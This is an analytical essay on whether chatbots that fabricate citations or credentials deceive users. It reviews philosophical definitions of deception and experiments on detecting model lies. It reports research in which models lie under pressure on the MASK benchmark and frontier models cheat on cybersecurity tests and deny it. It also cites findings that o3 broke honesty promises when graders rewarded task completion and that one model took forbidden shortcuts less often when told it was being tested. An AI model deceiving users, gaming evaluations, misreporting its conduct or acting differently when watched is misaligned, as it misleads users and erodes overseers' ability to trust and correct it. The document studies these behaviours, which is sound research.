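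The intention test is whether the chatbot would still have added a source if the user were certain to accept the advice about magnesium without one. Researchers could ask a chatbot the same question many times, with half the users mentioning that they already trust the answer. If references appeared just as often for those users, the chatbot would not be adding them to win the user over, and might be adding them only because answers of this kind usually have them. If references appeared less often, persuasion might be part of the reason, although the model could also have taken the remark as a hint to be brief. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for citations.

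Even a clear drop would not show an intention to mislead, because honest authors also cite to persuade and might not bother for a reader who already agreed. An honest author differs from a dishonest one in believing that the article exists, so both tests are needed. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the chatbot deceives a user who believes the article exists if it cites the article to persuade the user and would have done so even knowing that the article did not exist.

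*Tall Tales at Different Scales* gives a shorter argument for attributing intention to a model. It describes models that learned to lie during training because the evaluator made systematic mistakes, and it argues informally that their lies were intentional because training pushed them towards the goal of being rated truthful. The argument is weak where it infers the model's goal from the goal of training, because training can also produce a habit that happens to score well. It is also hard to apply to fabricated citations, which in Naboulsi's study rose most with supervised fine-tuning, when no evaluator was scoring the model's answers.

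### Do models have beliefs and intentions?

Many researchers would not accept a purely behavioural definition of belief. In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann distinguishes two main arguments that models have beliefs and intentions. One is that we explain people's behaviour by what they believe and want, rather than by their neurons, because that works better, and some philosophers think the same is true of language models and their weights.

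Critics reply that the descriptions do not fit very well. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's or an animal's do. Changing the model's input easily changes its beliefs, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A person who believes that Paris is the capital of France still believes it when a friend starts telling a story.

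The other argument relies on what researchers find inside models, including patterns of activity that track whether a statement is true. Thormann considers it unclear whether these patterns guide behaviour as beliefs and desires would. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that understanding the computation better might not be enough, because we do not know how a description of what a model computes relates to a description of what it intends. A single variable could correspond to an intention, but the relation may be more complicated.

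Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present models cannot make assertions. Almotahari uses "assertion" to mean passing on knowledge through cooperation, and a cooperative speaker is disposed to take proper account of the other person's goal in the conversation. Almotahari thinks that current models lack the respect this involves. If that is right, the chatbot in *Reference* has not falsely asserted anything. It could still have deceived someone, because deception does not require a statement.

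Almotahari also describes, but ultimately rejects, a reply to the simpler argument that models cannot assert because they have no beliefs. An airport announcement seems to inform passengers in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it. Calling the computer's version a "quasi-assertion" would not change how passengers learn their gate. The same reply could be made about deception, since a user who believes in a nonexistent article is wrong in the same way whether a person or a chatbot made it up.

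### Weaker substitutes for belief and desire

Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, first sets a minimal condition for being capable of deception and then describes how the systems that meet it differ. A system meets the condition if it can behave in a way that causes false beliefs, and does so because those beliefs help it achieve its goals. Its goals are whichever ones an observer finds it useful to attribute to it to explain its behaviour. The second step describes the system along five dimensions: skilfulness, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness and situational awareness. Two chatbots that invent references could both meet the minimal condition but differ greatly on these dimensions. One might attach a stock reference to every answer, while the other might choose journals that a particular user is likely to trust.

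Thormann objects that a condition like Dung's, if used as a definition of deception, would count some honest mistakes. In his example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday when it is Monday. John makes fun of her, and she shows him the phone to stop him. He comes to believe it is Tuesday, which serves her goal, but she believes it too, so she has not deceived him. Thormann acknowledges that Dung did not offer the condition as a full definition, and that Dung agrees beliefs matter more than goals in systems that have beliefs.

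Thormann's definition keeps the structure of the traditional one but replaces beliefs and desires with less demanding states, which he calls g-beliefs and g-desires ("g" for generalised). Their joint function is to produce behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. Each must also be able to vary independently of the other and so lead to different behaviour. A thermostat meets the definition minimally, with its temperature reading as the g-belief and its target setting as the g-desire. A table does not, because it cannot respond differently when circumstances change.

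On this account, a system strategically deceives someone if its behaviour causes them to have a false belief, it g-believes the truth, and it behaves this way because it g-desires that they have the false belief and g-believes that the behaviour will produce it. A thermostat cannot meet these conditions, since none of its states are about what anyone believes.

Thormann applies the definition to a model that has falsely learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. The model tells a user that the emoji exists and, when asked for a source, links to one of the forum posts. The user is convinced, but this is an error rather than deception because the model answered in line with its g-beliefs. The link at least leads to a real page, whereas the article in *Reference* is invented. Even so, Thormann's definition excludes the *Reference* case unless the chatbot g-believes that the article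 does not exist. Having no view is not enough, so the definition would also exclude the case of Michael and his bridge.

Thormann also says that hallucinations in general are not strategic deception, because they do not come from a desire to make the reader believe something. This follows from his use of "hallucination" to mean an incidental falsehood. It does not establish that any particular invented reference is a hallucination in that sense.

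### Four mistaken inferences

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a simple program to show that an output can look deceitful without a deceitful process behind it. The program tosses one coin to choose between writing "I will trade on insider information" and "I will not", then another to choose between "I will admit this to the user" and "I will not". A quarter of the time, the output describes a plan to break the rules and hide it, although nothing in the program selected concealment for its effect on the user. Shkolnikov describes four mistaken inferences that researchers make from such outputs, and tests each on two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

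*Deferred commitment* is the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice or reason. Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten options because no choice had been made. When the prompt had specified the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. Likewise, a chatbot that admits "I made that article up" may be producing a plausible reply to an accusation, so the admission does not show that it knew the article did not exist when it cited it.

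*Selection misattribution* is the mistake of assuming that a model's output was the option it gave the highest probability. Models usually choose each word partly at random, in proportion to its probability, so they sometimes produce a less probable answer. Shkolnikov asked models yes-or-no questions about an equipment log available to them. When the sampling settings left a false answer possible, about one in five sampled answers was false. False answers occurred even when the model gave the true answer a higher probability. In a reference, one wrong surname chosen this way can be enough that the reference matches no real article.

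*Utility misattribution* is the mistake of assuming that a model prefers a falsehood because it misleads. This comes close to the intention test, and Shkolnikov's experiment on it is the best evidence in the paper that something like an intention can affect what a model says. The model played a trading system that had used an inside tip, and its manager, Amy, asked whether it had received non-public information. In some versions Amy already knew about the tip, so a denial could not mislead her. When she did not know, the preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. These effects varied greatly with the wording of the question, from 59 and 25 points when it was framed positively to only 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively.

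Researchers could run a similar experiment on references by telling a chatbot either that the reader will look up every source or that the reader has no way to. If the chatbot invented fewer articles when told the reader would check, it might be inventing them partly because they could mislead someone. But being told this might also make the chatbot more careful in general, so researchers would have to see whether its other errors fell by as much.

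*Emergence misattribution* is the mistake of concluding that a deceptive strategy originated in the model, when the prompt or the training data may have supplied it. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) assumes that deception requires intentions and that language models have none, so its author, Hagendorff, wrote goals into the prompts. GPT-4 then chose the deceptive option in at least 98% of the simpler tasks. This shows that the model could work out how to deceive, but Hagendorff supplied the aim. In Shkolnikov's own test, supplying a deceptive tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with supplying only a motive.

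Shkolnikov's definition of deceit requires an intent to mislead but allows the objective to come from someone else, just as an employee who lies on a manager's orders has still lied. The source of the objective matters more for whether the model is an agent with purposes of its own, and Shkolnikov thinks no existing experiment has shown that a model is such an agent.

### For and against requiring intent

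The main reason to require intent is that deception and error call for different responses. If a chatbot invents articles because it cannot tell them from real ones, giving it a library catalogue should help a good deal. If it cites whatever will persuade the user, it may use the catalogue to find real articles that do not support its claim. The risks also differ. Thormann expects a system that keeps track of what its listeners believe to be better at deceiving them, because it can adapt to each one. Deception that arises from role-play may be easier to prevent because, as Berger and Dung argue, it should stop if the model switches to a character with no use for it.

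Blame also depends on intent. We think worse of a colleague who invents a source than of one who misremembers one, even if both send us looking for something that doesn't exist.

The main objection to requiring intent is that it could excuse every system whose inner states are in dispute, which at present means every language model. That dispute might last a long time, since Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends, and researchers do not yet know how to recognise an intention inside a model. The harm to readers is the same with or without intent. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, writes that a system able to persuade people to buy a harmful product "poses a danger regardless of what's going on inside its head". He proposes holding AI-generated content to stricter standards than those for humans, and judging it by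 its effect on what people believe.

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues suggest that, when the aim is to reduce risk, we should ask whether people would treat the behaviour as deceptive if a human did it. We would accuse a scholar of deception for inventing an article with authors and page numbers, because a person could hardly do this without knowing it. The comparison therefore assumes knowledge, and whether a chatbot has that knowledge is in dispute.

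The objection about excuses is strong against any rule that makes deception the only ground for complaint, but weaker against the view that deception by definition requires intent. Saying that a model did not deceive anyone need not excuse the company that runs it. Stability was liable for watermarks that nobody intended, and an operator can be at fault for carelessly letting a chatbot give out licence numbers. There is still a danger that a company describing its product will turn "no one has shown an intention" into "the model is honest".

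### The four cases

*Watermark* is not deception under an intent-based definition. The generator would have produced the grey banner regardless of what the user concluded from it, and the developer did not want it there.

*Reference* has not been shown to be deception and is probably an error. If the user believes the article exists, they have a false belief, and on Carson's definition it may be enough that the chatbot had no view about whether the article was real. But there is no good evidence that the chatbot added the reference in order to be believed, and a habit of including sources in answers would produce the same text. The experiments with trusting users and with readers who check could change this conclusion.

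*Doctor* is the strongest candidate. A chatbot may have no information from its training about whether some article on magnesium exists, but developers train chatbots extensively to identify themselves as AI, so it is much more likely to have something like the belief that it holds no medical licence. It also gives the number in answer to a direct question, and a false "yes" has an obvious effect on someone who asks sincerely. But the model may be trying to convince a real patient, or only continuing a scene for a fictional one, and we cannot tell which from a single exchange. If the chatbot gave the number less often to users who said they could look it up, that would be some evidence that it was trying to convince them.

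If anyone deceives in *Letter*, it is the user. All three traditional conditions hold if the user passes the letter off as genuine and somebody believes it. The user has told the model nothing about who will read the letter. The model's position would be less clear if the user had explained that the letter had to convince a school, and the model had chosen a more official-looking seal for that reason. The model would have been serving the user's aim, but under Shkolnikov's definition an outside objective can still make an act deceitful.

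## How can one test whether a model knew a mark was false?

If deception requires intent, whether the chatbot in *Reference* deceived its user depends partly on what information it had about the article it cited. The citation reveals little about this, because an invented reference reads the same whether or not the model had any sign that the article didn't exist. To find out more, researchers have to question the model further, examine its internal activity or vary its circumstances. The results of these methods support quite different conclusions, though people may describe any of them as "the model knew".

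| Finding about invented articles | What it shows about knowledge | What it shows about intent |
|---|---|---|
| The model names different authors each time | It lacked the information | Nothing |
| Its internal activity differs between real and invented references, but its answers express no doubt | It had some relevant information, which it may not have used | Very little |
| In neutral conversations, it consistently answers that the article does not exist | It can identify the article as invented | Ignorance is probably not the explanation, but habit or role-play might be |
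| It invents more articles for readers who cannot check them | Nothing about any particular article | Being believed may be part of the reason for inventing them |

As the case of Michael and the bridge showed, under some definitions a lack of information does not rule out deception. A model could also guess more freely when nobody will check, without having identified any particular article as false. The best evidence of an intention to mislead would be that a model consistently denies an article's existence in neutral conversations but cites it to readers who cannot look it up.

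### Asking who wrote it

In OpenAI's example, one chatbot gave three different titles for the same dissertation, which suggests that it did not have the title. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used this kind of disagreement as a test. They asked each of six models for five computer science references on each of 200 topics, and counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact title found nothing. GPT-4, the best of the six, invented 46.8% of its titles.

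Next, they asked the same model in three separate sessions who had written each work, and had it rate how much the lists of names overlapped. The idea comes from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. For comparison, the researchers also asked directly whether each work existed, ten times for each wording, and counted the yes answers.

The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real reference scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For GPT-4, the question about authors scored 0.878 and the best direct question scored 0.887. The question about authors worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither method worked well for the three weakest models.

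Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test can also fail on real works, because a model may recognise a title but not recall its authors.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in a sense "know" when it is hallucinating references. The question about authors does not fully support that conclusion, because the model produces one list of names in each session and only the researcher sees that the three lists differ. The differences show that the model lacked the information, but not that it had any sign of lacking it. Asking directly whether the work exists gives better evidence of knowledge, because a "no" is the model's own answer to that question.

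*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) checks an answer passage by passage against other answers, including those of other models. This may catch more errors, but a disagreement between two models is even weaker evidence of what either one knew.

Newer models still fill gaps with plausible details. In Szeider's *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for papers and changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". It also made up page numbers when the real ones were unavailable. Replacing an unfamiliar name with a more common one looks more like a result of how models predict text than an attempt to convince anyone, since the correct name would have been at least as convincing.

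### Neutral questions and pressure

One can also compare what a model says when it has a reason to state a falsehood with what it says when it has none. The best-known test of this kind is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a known fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

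In MASK, one prompt puts the model under pressure, for instance by making it the spokesperson for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, with two more indirect questions if the answer is a yes or no. A second model extracts the answer from each reply, and software compares them. If the neutral answers agree with each other and the answer under pressure contradicts them, MASK counts a lie. If the neutral answers vary, it records "no belief" and does not count a lie.

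In March 2025, the share of examples on which models lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more often, so the test measures something other than knowledge. In August 2026, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, by Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, reported on newer open models in 12 settings, some taken from MASK. Qwen3-235B lied in 20.1% of cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 41.7%. These rates are not comparable with the 2025 ones because most of the settings are different. They also depend on the labelling. When GPT-5 reviewed the apparent lies with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed.

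Ren and colleagues adopt a definition of lying that requires intent, but they build intent into MASK's scenarios and do not check for it in each answer. None of the scenario types is about references. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six, and the nearest is "fabricated statistics", in which a model invents or manipulates numbers.

Researchers could easily apply the same procedure to false marks. In *Reference*, they would ask the chatbot several times, in fresh conversations, whether the article on magnesium exists. If its answers varied, the case would count as "no belief", and many invented references might fall into this category. In *Doctor*, the chatbot would probably answer consistently that it holds no medical licence, so the licence number would count as a lie. But the chatbot gave the number while playing a role, and it is unclear whether MASK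 can distinguish role-play from lying.

### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind make this objection in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. In a MASK scenario like Berger and Dung's example of the secret agent and the president, Gemini 2.5 Pro denied a security breach and described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked Gemini models whether they were likely to meet such prompts in real use, the models judged most of MASK's scenarios much less plausible than real users' prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have drawn attention to the artificiality. A model might therefore not treat the scenario as fiction until someone asks.

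Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also found a case in which a prompt seemed to change what the model believed. After a MASK scenario, the message "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" almost always made Gemini identify itself correctly. But when its instructions said that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it was very difficult to get Gemini to say it was anything else. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They infer that the plainer instruction had changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was not lying when it said it was Qwen, even though it would have answered differently elsewhere.

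This is another reason to tell the chatbot in *Doctor* that the role-play is over. If it then describes itself as an AI, the role probably hadn't replaced its information about itself, though it could have been either performing or lying. If it keeps claiming to be a physician, researchers cannot assume that its neutral answer still held during the conversation.

The objection is weaker for *Reference*, where nobody asked the chatbot to play anyone. But context could still affect its answers, because once a reference is part of a conversation, the model predicts its next words from text in which the article seems to exist. Researchers should therefore ask about the article in a fresh conversation, although the answer may differ from what the model would have said when it produced the reference.

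### Reading internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. They run labelled examples through the model and record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes the text. They then fit a formula such as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of their weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the example belongs to one class rather than the other, such as "true" rather than "false". Finally, they test the formula on examples they did not use to fit it.

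Naboulsi also tried this method on citations. He used a compressed 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 because he had no budget left for the 70-billion-parameter model he had planned to use. He trained a probe on 4,026 true and false statements from two general question sets, then applied it to 4,587 citations that the model had written, of which 2,363 were fabricated. He also trained a probe of the same kind on half of the citations and tested it on the other half, which came from different questions.

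| Training examples | Test examples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | Other true and false statements | 0.947 |
| True and false statements | Real and fabricated citations | 0.434 |
| Real and fabricated citations | Citations from other questions | 0.886 |

The probe for general truthfulness did no better than chance on citations. It scored 0.434, and the gap below the chance level of 0.5 is probably noise. Naboulsi shuffled the training labels and refitted the probe twenty times, and six of those twenty probes scored at least as far from 0.5. The best score from any layer of the model was only 0.528.

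The probe trained on citations found an internal sign that the model's citations were fabricated, which the probe trained on statements about science had missed. A probe looks for one weighted combination of activations, the w in the formula, and the combination that separates true statements about science from false ones need not separate real articles from invented ones. A low score shows only that this particular combination does not carry the information. Even if a probe trained on citations had failed, the signal might have been in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

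Fabricated citations might also be more common in answers to hard questions, so the successful probe could have been detecting difficulty. Naboulsi tested this with a probe trained to predict how readily the base model offers any citation for a question. That probe scored only 0.522 on the same citations. The difficulty measure had only five levels, but the gap between the two probes' scores is large.

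The score of 0.886 does not show that the model knew which citations were false. The signal might reflect only how familiar the names and titles are, and the experiment doesn't show that it affects what the model writes. Naboulsi also averaged the activations over the whole citation, so the signal may have appeared only after the model had written most of the reference, too late to influence the choice to cite. He writes that fabricated citations are consistent with a model that doesn't represent the difference between real and invented references. His probe result is slight evidence against that explanation for this model, since its activations do differ between the two.

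Other detectors also do worse on kinds of example they weren't trained on. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to recognise their own lies, which raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. The AUC was only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

Evaluating a detector also requires examples in which a model is known to believe the opposite of what it says, and finding those is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to avoid this problem by training 13 test models with hidden habits. One type invented academic citations when answering questions about AI safety and denied it when asked. The researchers verified each model's belief from its chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

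Detectors based on activations or word probabilities worked fairly well on models that were merely told to lie, with median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Their accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the specially trained models. A judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Their test concerned the model's denial that it invents citations, so a detector that did well on it might still fail on the citations themselves.

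### Confessions

Shkolnikov's experiments with secret choices suggest that a chatbot's admission that it invented an article is weak evidence of what it knew when it cited the article. Ren and colleagues found that confessions still carry some information. They followed GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to remove the pressure to lie, and its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. But the model could have worked this out by rereading the conversation, as an outsider could. Hopkins and colleagues found that models detected lies better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" If confessions drew on a private record of what the model had known, one would expect the opposite. A model playing a role may also tend to stay in character, which could explain part of the difference.

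In another of their settings, models chose a wrong answer because it had a star beside it, then gave a plausible explanation that never mentioned the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the real cause. In that case, the model is not concealing the cause, and questioning it further will not reveal it.

Denials are no more reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

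Asking a chatbot whether it invented a reference can itself prompt a confession. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which trainers unknowingly cued the signs they hoped to see. The paper recommends control conditions. For confessions, the obvious control is to make the same accusation about real references. Suppose that a chatbot confesses to inventing 90% of its fake references but also 60% of its real ones. If half of its references are fake, a confession raises the probability that a given one is fake only from 50% to 60%.

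If a chatbot confessed only to the fakes, this would show that it could identify them afterwards, with the complete reference and an accusation in front of it. It might not have been able to identify them while writing them.

### Readers who can check

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is to watch what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it whines just as much, that suggests a habit. For a chatbot, the sceptical owner would be a reader who looks up every reference.

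Researchers could state in the prompt whether the reader will check, but the model may take this as a sign that it is being tested. In November 2026, a researcher writing as peralice reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that one line describing a task as part of a benchmark cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but it suggests this problem may be getting worse.

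In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) supply the information through training instead of the prompt. They train two copies of a model on invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Each copy's documents describe the opposite preference, and both copies then get the same task. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, which had received no safety training, broke an explicit promise to be honest 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

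Researchers could use the same method for citations, with documents about readers in place of graders, though no one seems to have published such an experiment. It would be best to vary which sources the readers can check. One copy would be trained on documents in which readers can look up journal articles but not books, and the other on documents in which the reverse is true. Both sets would describe about the same amount of checking, to keep one copy from simply becoming more careful than the other.

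The test should measure the share of each copy's articles, and the share of its books, that are invented. Comparing the number of each would be misleading, because an honest chatbot might well recommend more articles to readers who can find articles. Suppose that the copy whose readers can look up articles invents 10% of its articles and 40% of its books, and the other copy does the reverse. Imitation and simply complying with a request for sources would not explain this pattern, since both copies received the same requests and started with the same training.

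Carelessness could still explain this reversal, since people often take less trouble over work that nobody will inspect, without meaning to mislead anyone. Researchers would therefore also ask each copy about its invented references several times, in fresh and neutral conversations. A similar reversal among references that the model consistently identifies as nonexistent would support intent, because the model would then be leaving out sources it can recognise as false when the reader could find out, and including them when the reader could not.

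A habit from training might still produce that result if graders could check articles but not books, or the reverse. Researchers could test this with a kind of checking that is unlikely to have occurred in training, such as a reader whose neighbour owns every volume of one journal. If the model invented fewer references to that journal but not to others, a fixed habit would be a poor explanation. If both copies invented the same shares of articles and books, that would be evidence against intent, provided each copy could correctly say what its readers could look up.

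## Can a mark deceive when nobody intends it to?

Experiments on what a model knew, or on how it treats readers who can check, matter most if deception requires intent. Biologists don't require intent in animals. A hoverfly has yellow and black stripes but no sting, and some predators that avoid wasps avoid it too. The fly doesn't know what a wasp is, yet many biologists and philosophers would call its colouring deceptive. Some AI researchers think we should judge chatbots similarly. There is less agreement on whether deception without intent means causing false beliefs, gaining something from them, or behaving in a way that exists because it misleads.

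### A pattern of false beliefs

Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" by a system that is pursuing something other than the truth. An AI system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals. It only has to behave in a regular way that tends to produce false beliefs, because its training aims at something other than truth, such as winning a game, pleasing users or imitating text. The definition is therefore based mostly on effects, with an added condition on their cause.

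A statement's effects can reveal deception that a fact-checker would miss. In the game Hoodwinked, AI agents playing a killer often made remarks like "It's so sad to see that Billy has died." Billy had died, but such remarks made players who had not seen the murder less likely to identify the killer. Park and colleagues think it reasonable to call this deceptive, because it regularly caused false beliefs that served the agent's goal.

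Invented references are harder to classify. Park and colleagues treat chatbots' confabulations as inaccuracies, not deception. But they do count it as deception when a model imitates its training text by repeating a common misconception, such as that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. The article in *Reference* is a confabulation, but it probably also results from imitation, since references so often follow medical claims. The classification may have to depend on whether the behavior is "systematic", in which case one invented article would be an inaccuracy, but a chatbot that routinely supported its advice with invented articles would be deceiving its users.

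Shkolnikov considers this definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced a falsehood. A model may repeat an error only because it learned it from Wikipedia, which is different from producing a falsehood for its effect on the reader. Park and colleagues might well accept this, since they describe their interest as more behavioural than philosophical.

*A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models* (Ryder, 2026) builds on their categories, also without referring to mental states. Ryder ranks deceptive behaviours by how deeply they compromise people's means of correcting a false belief. By that measure, a false reference may be worse than a false claim, because a reader would use the reference to check the claim.

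### The broken clock

A stopped station clock gives a false belief to almost every passenger who trusts it, but it would be odd to say that it deceives them. If causing a false belief were enough for deception, the clock would be a deceiver, and so would anyone who misled others through an honest mistake. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the word nearly that broadly in *Banal deception and human-AI ecosystems*, where they classify false, inaccurate or misleading information from chatbots as "banal" deceptive behaviour. Thormann objects that behavioural definitions do not consistently separate deception from error. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, hold that any acceptable definition must separate the two.

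Requiring a pattern doesn't exclude the clock, whose errors are very regular. Park and colleagues could reply that a clockmaker aims only at showing the right time. That would exclude clocks, but developers train chatbots to predict text and to please raters, so almost any mistake a chatbot makes regularly might count as deception. By that standard, a chatbot that always gave the wrong year for an obscure battle would be deceiving people, which seems too harsh.

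The clock is not deceptive even if somebody should have foreseen the misreading. The station manager knows that passengers rely on the clock and could cover it with a sheet, which is a good reason to complain about the manager.

### A gain for the sender

A stopped clock gains nothing when someone misses a train. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey that is also titled *AI Deception*, use this kind of difference to separate deception from error. They borrow their definition from the study of animal signals. A sender, such as a chatbot, produces a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if

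1. the action brings the sender an actual or potential gain,
2. the action is a rational response to the belief, and
3. the belief conflicts with the sender's own.

The receiver can be a person, another AI system or a grader in training.

Chen and colleagues use invented references as an example. A model that makes them up because it has no access to real ones has made an error, even if the references happen to look insightful and get good feedback. Inventing them becomes deception when the model consistently uses false information to gain trust or influence decisions. Chen and colleagues propose three observable signs: the falsehood becomes more likely as its benefit rises, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does.

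Invented references clearly recur, though it is harder to show that they become more common as the payoff rises. Naboulsi's post-trained models invented more of them when he asked for citations, but instruction-following could explain that as well as a payoff could. Experiments on readers are needed to show whether a reference changes what people believe and do.

It is also unclear what a chatbot gains. Chen and colleagues mention continued use and positive evaluations. A positive evaluation changes the model during training. After release, continued use mainly benefits the company, and the model isn't affected if the user in *Reference* buys magnesium. The third condition has a different problem, because it compares the user's belief with the model's even though Chen and colleagues want to avoid assumptions about mental states. If the chatbot has no view about whether the article exists,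 the user's belief has nothing to conflict with.

Artiga and Paternotte argue that deception doesn't require a gain. People tell white lies to help the listener, and in one experiment some participants told lies that left them slightly worse off and someone else much better off. A definition of deception that requires a gain would exclude these lies, unless "gain" included whatever the liar wanted.

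### What the stripes are for

Artiga and Paternotte instead define deception by function. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the heart's function. On this view, something is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. Hoverflies have stripes because predators mistook their striped ancestors for wasps and left them alone, so the stripes are deceptive when they fool a predator. The station clock's error isn't deceptive, because the clock exists to tell the time.

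But suppose the clock in a pub has run twenty minutes slow for years. The landlord repairs anything that loses money, but the clock has never lost him any, because customers who trust it stay for another drink. He has never noticed this. On a function-based definition, the clock arguably deceives people, because it has stayed slow as a result of misleading them.

*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (Krstić, 2024) applies this approach to people, and the book *Deception and Self-Deception* (Krstić, 2025) extends it to self-deception. One of Krstić's examples is a low-ranking monkey that gives a leopard alarm when a strange male tries to join the group. The others flee up the trees and the stranger stays out. This is deception, but if the monkey gives the same alarm because he mistook a bush for a leopard, he has only made an error.

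His human examples are more contentious. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to widen their pupils. Wide pupils are a sign of sexual arousal, and Krstić argues that this false impression made the women more attractive. They could not have known this, and simply thought large pupils were beautiful. Krstić calls such behaviour deceptive but not deceitful, a word he reserves for people who intend to mislead. He says the same of a television presenter whose subtle make-up makes him look years younger. Some people will think this counts too many things as deception. The label "deceptive" is easier to accept for false references, because citing an article commits the writer to its existence in a way that wearing make-up does not commit anyone to an age.

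In *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), Artiga and Paternotte describe a deceptive trait as a partial copy whose function is to give the observer the same picture of the world that the real thing would, but a false one. It doesn't have to copy a particular original. One moth's caterpillar looks like a snake but not like any particular species of snake, and a liar can use a sentence that nobody has said before. An invented reference could likewise be a copy of references in general.

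A copy does not have to be good to deceive. Some hoverflies are poor imitations of wasps, and biologists have long wondered why they persist. One possible explanation, according to Popular Science's *Flies disguised as wasps can’t fool birds*, is that poor mimics can still trick spiders and praying mantises, although birds are much better at telling them from wasps. A false reference may likewise fool a hurried reader but not a librarian, and misleading the hurried reader could still be its function.

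### Did false citations survive because they misled people?

Training selects a chatbot's habits, much as predators selected the hoverfly's stripes. On the account of function that Krstić uses, a trait can acquire a function by persisting as well as by reproducing. A connection in the brain, for example, can acquire a function if it persists because of something it did. This account fits language models fairly well, since training strengthens some of their habits and weakens others.

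If raters approved answers because they mistook invented references for real ones, and their approval strengthened the model's habit of inventing them, then the function of that habit would be to mislead, even though nobody intended it. But if the model merely learned the format of a reference and produces one wherever references usually appear, the false ones are a by-product, just as the heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping blood.

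Training may strengthen a broader habit than either description suggests, that of adding references, some real and some not. Artiga and Paternotte point out that a mistaken alarm call is not deceptive, since alarm calls exist because they have been right often enough. An invented reference resembles a mistaken alarm if most of the references that raters approved were real, but it is more like the hoverfly's stripes if most were invented. Developers could check which is true in their stored training answers, though none seems to have published such a count.

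It also matters why raters prefer answers with references. A rater who likes references because they make an answer look tidy has not acquired a false belief from them. A reward model that only counts references, like the simple one Naboulsi built, may have no belief that could be false.

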